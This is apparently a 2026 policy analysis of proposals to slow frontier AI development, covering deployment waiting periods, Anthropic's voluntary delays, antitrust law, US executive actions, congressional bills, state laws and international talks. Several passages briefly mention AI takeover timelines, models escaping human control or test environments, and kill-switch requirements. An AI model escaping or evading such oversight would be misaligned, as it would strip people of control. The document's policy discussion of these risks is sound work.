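Gould and Bostock point out that 126 days is far less than the extra year or two Amodei hoped for in September. Lengthening the wait from 14 days to 60 adds 89 days of delay, or a little under two days for each extra day of waiting. If that rate continued, gaining a full year would take a wait of about six months after every major model, though this is a rough extrapolation from two results, not something they calculated. The AI Futures Project suggests an even longer wait, with companies using only models at least nine months old for AI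 research.

A regulator must also decide when a model is capable enough to require a wait. Suppose a rule applies to improvements of 10 points on some test (the numbers here are invented), and a company improves its model by 4 points at a time. If the regulator compares each version with the one before, the company never has to wait. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes comparing each version with the last model that completed a wait. The third version would then trigger the rule, because it is 12 points better than that model.

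Her version would also have the developer give an auditor a digital fingerprint of the model before the waiting period starts. An auditor could later check that the company had tested the same model it went on to use. She would start with a 10-day wait and might raise it to 90 days, because some problems, such as those that arise when many agents work together, take longer to find.

### What Anthropic does already

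Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research that makes later models more capable, but may use it for safety and security work. The Straits Times took the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 days as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. The two figures also give a rough idea of how long a restriction Anthropic will accept alone and how long a restriction it would accept if the law also bound its rivals.

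The company has also delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. It will wait longer if its security and safety work isn't ready. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

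Lifland estimates that a six-week delay sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though it may matter a good deal commercially. The company's other research continues, so the training run can begin later with better methods. Lifland thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the effect. He considers the 14-day wait more valuable, provided Anthropic keeps it up as progress accelerates, partly because it lets the company practise.

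Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, describes other steps Anthropic has taken. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Dozens of technical staff had already moved from capabilities work to safety and security, and more than 100 others are now moving. The company has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. These changes could make Anthropic safer even if they barely slow it down, but Amodei calls them experiments, so the company can end them when it likes.

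### How it compares with the independent plans

| Plan | What sets off the halt or delay | How long it lasts | What it does about foreign rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated Pausing | A model fails a danger test | Until the model reaches a safety threshold | Little, because it expects short pauses and a lasting American lead |
| A Narrow Path | Countries pass the laws | At least 20 years | Adds a treaty and international institutions |
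| The MIRI draft | The United States and China bring a treaty into force | Possibly decades | Joint inspections, sanctions and, as a last resort, force |
| Plan A | The United States and China make a deal | About ten years | Shared limits, with each side able to destroy the other's data centres |
| Amodei's outline | A much stronger model, or a model whose safeguards don't match its capabilities | 60 to 90 days at first for the wait; until safety improves for a blocked model | Keeps any slowdown shorter than the American lead, tightens export controls and seeks coordination with China |

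The waiting period ends on a known date, which makes its exit condition easy but means it could end before anyone had fixed a serious problem. The government would then have to use its power to block the model, which requires judging the model too dangerous. Coordinated Pausing avoids a fixed date but needs a safety threshold that its authors couldn't specify.

The largest difference is over China. Amodei wrote in September that democracies can't slow down by more than their lead over China without letting Chinese projects overtake them. In November he said that lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A four-month delay fits within it, a one-year delay would use up all of it even at the top of his range, and a two-year delay would exceed it. Getting the time he wanted in September would therefore require China's agreement, a longer lead, or both. He wants to tighten export controls as well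 as talk to China, but China may be reluctant to slow down for a country that is trying to widen its lead.

Lifland thinks international agreement is probably essential. He expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, and he doesn't think researchers are a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate Plan A or a full shutdown. If China was determined to race, he would resume, but as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei's outline makes sense if a year of careful work is enough to make AI safe, but if it takes ten years, a domestic law can only help countries prepare for an agreement.

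### Why agreeing to slow down may be illegal

Amodei acknowledged in September that some coordination between companies would be legally difficult without the government's help. The main obstacle is antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade, and an agreement to produce less is a classic example. If four companies agreed not to release a better model for six months, their customers would wait longer for an improvement, and none of the four would have to cut prices or improve its service to keep up with the others.

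Good motives may not protect the companies from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose members had agreed not to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the Court replied that Congress had already chosen competition. Courts are more tolerant when competitors develop safety standards together, so agreeing on a shared test would carry less legal risk than agreeing to a delay.

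A company may also decide by itself to slow down, and rivals may jointly ask the government for a law. They face legal risk if they promise each other to slow down. Anyone who sued them would have to prove an agreement, because similar public statements are not enough by themselves.

Amodei has asked the US government for an antitrust waiver. But Constantin points out that nobody in Europe could grant one, so a US waiver might leave the companies open to antitrust action there. Regulators could also publish guidance on which safety information rivals may share. Guidance wouldn't stop customers from suing, though an exemption passed by Congress might.

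A law that imposed the same waiting period on every company would avoid most of the problem, since each would be obeying the government, not its competitors. Alaga and Schuett's mutual auditor was an earlier attempt to keep rivals from having to deal with each other directly. Embedded evaluators could serve a similar purpose if they reported their findings to a regulator rather than to other companies.

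### Trump, Sacks and the White House

President Trump rejected the companies' request. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and that Republicans in Congress have followed his lead. Parekh writes that Washington called the September appeal a hoax. Two days after the appeal, Trump insisted that he was not downplaying the risk, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026).

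David Sacks, a former official in Trump's administration, told the companies to slow down voluntarily if they meant what they said. He wrote that waiting for the government would prove that their call for a slowdown was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt. He also argued that a slowdown would let China catch up.

Anthropic has since met part of his challenge with its 14-day wait and its training delay. The charge of regulatory capture is stronger against the audits and risk assessments in Amodei's November plan, which rich companies could most easily afford, than against the waiting period. The waiting period would hurt the leader most, because its best model would go unused while companies that are catching up could keep using the models they already have. A company that wanted rules to protect its lead would therefore be unlikely to choose a waiting period.

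The White House has accepted some of the companies' ideas. Amodei writes that the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI chief executives signed, recommended industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. The White House also moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. These measures could make a later slowdown easier to verify, but they don't require anyone to slow down.

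### Too little or too much

Many outside critics think the companies are offering far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI companies to a driver lost in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He writes that the driver should stop, but Amodei proposes slowing from 90 km/h to about 85. Häggström calculates that six generations of models with a 14-day wait each would give humanity at most 84 extra days. Even that may be too high, given Gould and Bostock's figure of 37 days.

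He also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its rivals do. In his view, a company on course to destroy the world must take any chance to delay that, whatever others do. He wants companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness, a position supporters call SURA. Scott Alexander has argued against SURA, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin have criticised his argument. Williams and Freund argued that a leading company's sacrifice might push governments to act. If it didn't, the company would lose its influence over how others build AI.

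Other critics doubt that a law could come in time. Jurkovic (2026, *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*) thinks superintelligence may arrive in early 2028 and that avoiding catastrophe may require a pause or a sharp slowdown within 6 to 12 months. He would lobby the companies and California first, and thinks Congress or the Trump administration might act that quickly only after an incident about ten times as severe as the break-in at Hugging Face. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. If this timing is right, the 14-day wait matters more than the proposed law, because it is already in force.

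The companies' motives are hard to judge from the record. Berkowitz suggests that endorsing a slowdown may have been their only way to avoid harsher rules, with the midterm elections 51 days away and Senator Bernie Sanders pushing for a forced pause. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public. But OpenAI postponed its own share sale, and both companies have delayed training. A company that wanted only good publicity could have published an essay and done nothing more. Still, these sacrifices are small compared with a danger that Amodei himself considers catastrophic.

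Mowshowitz's criticism doesn't depend on Amodei being insincere. Amodei believes that if Anthropic leads the field and behaves responsibly, other companies will copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. He admits that leading the field also speeds it up. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's best practices are still "woefully inadequate", so copying them would do little to offset the faster race to superintelligence.

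Opponents of a slowdown make the opposite complaint. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had dissented two days before Amodei's September essay. Nvidia would lose sales if a law limited computing power, while the capability thresholds Amodei prefers would reduce its sales less directly.

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that never building superintelligence would be worse than accepting a moderate risk of extinction. The essay attributes AI's recent speed mainly to investment, which depends on investors expecting rapid progress. A pause could frighten them away, and AI would then improve only as fast as chips get cheaper. This is a reasonable objection to a halt that lasts for years, but it has less force against a wait of 60 or 90 days. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in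 early trading on the day it announced its own wait and the training delay. One morning's trading is thin evidence, but it gives no sign that investors were frightened.

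## What governments have done and proposed in 2026

Before the heads of the AI companies endorsed a slowdown in September, the US government had forced one of those companies to take models offline. It used export controls, which are designed to keep American technology from foreigners. Most other government measures of 2026 give officials information or a few weeks' notice. Several bills in Congress would let the government block a dangerous model, but none had passed by early December.

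### How Washington took two models offline

In April 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software flaws that hackers could have exploited. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, according to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. Under the order, the Treasury and two security agencies must develop a classified test of AI models' hacking ability, Axios reports in *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026). They must also design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft, which Trump did not sign, allowed 90 days, according to the LessWrong post *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*.

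As written, this order can only delay a release, and only if the developer agrees. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* notes that, according to the order's third section, nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, pre-clearance or permits.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the action as a chaotic federal ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Americans lost access too, perhaps because an online service can't easily check every customer's nationality. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, after 19 days.

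The government then limited access to another model simply by asking OpenAI. On 26 June the company confirmed that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a few organisations that the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

These cases show that a government can cut off access to a frontier model within days if it already has a suitable law. Export-control law largely exempts the Commerce Department from the public consultation and court review that slow most American regulators. But the law covers only foreign access, so it gave officials no clear way to prevent Anthropic from training a successor or using Mythos 5 in its own research. They could have disrupted that research by treating access by foreign employees as an export, but American staff could have continued it.

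### A licence without published rules

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 Lawfare article, argues that the order and the interventions together amount to licensing. Think tanks on the left and right agree. The progressive Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says the events of June confirmed its prediction that the order would lead to involuntary pre-approval.

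If officials ask a company to hold back a finished model for six weeks, the order doesn't oblige the company to wait. But if it releases the model anyway, the Commerce Department may force it to withdraw the model the next day, after customers have started to rely on it. Most companies would therefore wait, just as they would for a licence.

An ordinary licensing law would also set the standard the company must meet, a time limit for the decision and a way to appeal. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it, and The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release details. The LessWrong post notes that most employees of AI companies have no security clearance, so even they can't learn how the system works. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the Fable shutdown the worst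 version of licensing, because it was arbitrary and came after the release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes the order as typical of an administration that prefers broad discretion to ordinary rules.

Secrecy also makes the government's motives hard to judge. The government had been feuding with Anthropic for almost a year over the company's limits on military uses of Claude, and some observers suspected that the shutdown was partly a punishment. If there had been a public standard, outsiders could have checked whether Fable 5 failed it.

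The US government now effectively licenses the release of the most capable models, but not their training or their use inside a company. The framework's test measures hacking ability, so a model that could automate AI research might pass if it weren't unusually good at hacking. Because the trigger for a halt is secret, China can't tell what the United States is holding back or why, so such a halt does little to persuade a rival to stop as well.

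The September accord between the White House and the companies is more open, but weaker. Trump and six AI firms agreed on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump then put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). On 3 December the task force agreed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX that the companies would hire outside safety auditors by the end of December and meet January deadlines for control standards and board reviews (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

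Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as nonbinding. If the auditors find reasons to stop a project, the company can ignore them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

### Three bills in Congress

In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was hard to reach and that Trump still opposed regulation. But proposals had been getting stricter since June, when Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft would have required developers of the most powerful models to submit to private verifiers licensed by the government. If a verifier thought a model was too dangerous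 to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*.

On 23 July the two introduced part of that draft as the FRONTIER Act. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* explains that the new version would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model, even one that its developer used only internally. Such an order is quicker than a lawsuit, but the secretary could issue one only against an imminent catastrophic risk.

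Trahan has since revised the bill, without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revision with two newer proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a draft by two House Democrats and a House Republican. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

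| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it could block | Dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards | Any advanced model without approval | Models that are unacceptably dangerous; it could also limit how fast capabilities grow |
| Stage | Development, internal use and release (July version) | Release | Internal use and release, with limits that could reach training |
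| Who tests | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Who decides | The commerce secretary (July version) | The new regulator | The commerce secretary; a federal testing centre could set the limits on growth |
| Progress by 4 December 2026 | Revised after its introduction in July | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |

The MONITOR Act is the only one of the three with a full release licence. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect turn the administration's current practice into law. Like any release licence, it would not cover a company's internal use of its own models.

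The FRONTIER Act might miss many important models. The July version defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in any later substantial modification, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer operations than that, according to Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. The definition would cover a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and then modified with another 3 × 10^25, but not a model that reached the same capability through better algorithms instead of the additional operations.

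Only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with the speed of AI development. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal testing centre, limit the "rate of growth in capabilities" of companies' models or the inputs used to develop them. CAISI could use this power to impose a waiting period like the one Amodei proposed, or to cap the computing power a company uses for research. It could also require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

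Most of these measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. If it passed in March 2027, they would take effect in September 2028. Kokotajlo's forecast in September gave even odds that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, and the AI Futures Project has since moved its forecasts earlier. Until the measures took effect, the government would rely on the emergency power to halt a model, which would start almost immediately. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the bill's authors, says this power would apply to "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It would suit a case like the attack on Hugging Face, but it is less suited to research that speeds up gradually, because there may be no single day when officials can call the danger immediate.

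Any of the bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control the new Congress, but they would need two-thirds of both houses to override a veto by Trump.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a smaller bipartisan bill, resembles the off switch. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). This would complement the other bills, because an emergency order has no effect if the developer can't carry it out. It would not help with copies that had already been stolen.

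### When a new law weakens the government

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft would give officials a power to block models but also restrict how they could use it. He thought the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is today to keep a dangerous model off the market.

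The power the government used in June was unusually broad, so almost any careful procedure would narrow it. Narrowing it is a real drawback if officials need to act overnight. But developers can prepare for a published rule, and a later president would find it harder to use the rule to punish a critic or drop it to help a friend. Companies and foreign governments are also more likely to trust a halt if they can see which conditions will end it. The SAFE AI Act combines emergency orders for urgent cases with standards for the rest.

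### Who would judge the models

A government with the power to order a halt also needs someone who can judge when to use it. CAISI tested models under Biden and still does, but the June order gives it no role. Axios reported that the centre was told to take down an announcement of new testing agreements shortly after it appeared, while the White House was working out the order. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) reports that the order relies instead on the National Security Agency, which specialises in intercepting communications and protecting government networks.

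*Check Before Launch*, a paper by the think tank Third Way that argues for mandatory reviews, says CAISI's $15 million budget is too small for systematic testing. Senior engineers in frontier AI earn between $500,000 and $3 million a year, so the whole budget would pay for between 5 and 30 of them, with nothing left for computing power. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes the same point about a blueprint for federal rules, warning that a required assessment is only as binding as CAISI's capacity allows.

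The bills differ on who should do the testing. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would use licensed private verifiers. The argument for this approach is that the tests needed to call a model safe don't exist yet. Much of the best work comes from small outside groups such as METR and Apollo Research, which depend on whatever access companies will give them. A licence and a legal right of access would let those groups grow. The Institute for Security and Technology replies that there are only about five frontier labs, so government testers could be quicker and more independent than a new industry of verifiers.

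Private verifiers also have an incentive to avoid calling for halts if developers choose and pay them, because a verifier that often did so might lose customers. Government evaluators avoid that problem, but they work for a president who may be feuding with the company or friendly with its owner. The SAFE AI Act's choice of government evaluators looks better for a decision as serious as a halt, provided that Congress pays for the staff and protects them from political pressure.

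### What the states require

State laws that are in force or soon will be mainly require developers to disclose information. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that after the fight over SB 1047, state bills put more weight on transparency and less on liability. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires such reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois passed a similar law in July. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

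These laws don't make a developer wait for permission to train or release a model. The main duties in New York's law apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a first violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, less than 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. A revenue test also excludes a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing, even if it is building a very dangerous model.

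The states could still make a later halt easier. A regulator may learn from an incident report that a model has escaped its test environment, and an auditor may find that a company has ignored its own promise to stop. For that reason, some advocates of federal rules worried about losing the state ones. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have blocked only new state laws on transparency, audits and incident reports. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. The three bills under consideration in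 December would leave stronger state laws in place.

### The UN, Paris and Beijing

None of these American measures binds developers in other countries. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, international meetings had shifted their focus from safety to investment, adoption and national control of AI. Governments discussed safety again in November 2026, but none offered to stop any AI development.

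On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The Call sets no common limit on risk, so a signatory could share an alarming test result and still release the model.

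Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). An independent overseer could become the judge that a coordinated pause needs. But Guterres can't compel anyone to create one, and a year is very short for an agreement with inspections, given that the START nuclear treaty took nine years.

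China's government has more power over its AI developers than the US government has over its own. Since 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment and register before they offer many AI services to the public, although officials have used these rules largely to control political content. On 3 November its economic planning agency announced that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for AI systems from development to use. Standards that cover development could lead to limits on training, but the agency did not announce any such limits.

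*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), a LessWrong post, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considered this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication.

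The essay is some evidence that people close to the Chinese leadership see the race as a stag hunt, in which China would stop if the United States did. But it is weak evidence of what China would sign, because a government that is behind has a reason to emphasise the danger of racing, whether or not it would slow down if it were ahead.

The United States and China are talking about AI, and the White House has moved to set up a hotline for reporting incidents, such as an AI system getting out of control. The hotline would not allow either country to inspect the other's data centres, and neither has agreed to limit training. The plans for a joint halt all require inspections or another way to verify compliance. Governments have not yet adopted even the first step of MIRI's proposed treaty, which is for each country to track its own chips.

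### The case against a power to halt

Opponents of halting powers can cite the events of June, when officials used a law meant for something else, under criteria outsiders could not check, against a company they were feuding with. Stratfor warned that such controls could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies develop and sell competing models. Withdrawing Mythos 5 also took it away from defenders, who could have used it to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers found them.

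A better law would resolve the complaint about secrecy, but not the one about China. The FRONTIER Act's industry critics also say that audits would be a burden. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported objections to the June draft's audits and data-sharing rules. Those objections are weaker against a power reserved for emergencies, which would put little burden on a careful company until officials used it.

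*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) makes the more fundamental argument that the speed of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what the models can do. The three researchers therefore want to reform institutions and to build up society's resilience (its ability to withstand and recover from harm), which they call the most neglected defence. They expect AI to be transformative and its capabilities to keep improving fast, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematical proofs, and on open-ended ones.

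The June order includes a resilience measure, a clearinghouse that the Treasury must set up to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities find and patch flaws in their software. Patching a flaw protects a hospital from every model that could exploit it, including Chinese models that no American order can withdraw and open models that nobody can recall. Regulators don't have to predict which model will be dangerous, and patching is worthwhile even if superintelligence never arrives.

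However, if organisations adapt slowly, that includes the ones that need defending. A criminal can start using a new model on the day it comes out, while a small hospital may take months to install the patches. This is a reason to delay the release of some models, as the 30-day review could do, and to use that time for repairs. Resilience is also less promising against dangers that have no patch. Barnett and Scher point out that some biological weapons look much easier to build than to stop.

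Much of the disagreement depends on whether AI could cause a harm from which society can't recover. If the worst cases resemble a very bad cyberattack, governments can learn from each one, and a power to halt development would rarely be worth its drawbacks and the risk of abuse. If AI could permanently escape human control, security patches would not be enough, and governments would need the power before that happened. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that governments should plan around a permanent loss of control, whereas the SAFE AI Act's emergency power is meant to prepare the government for one.
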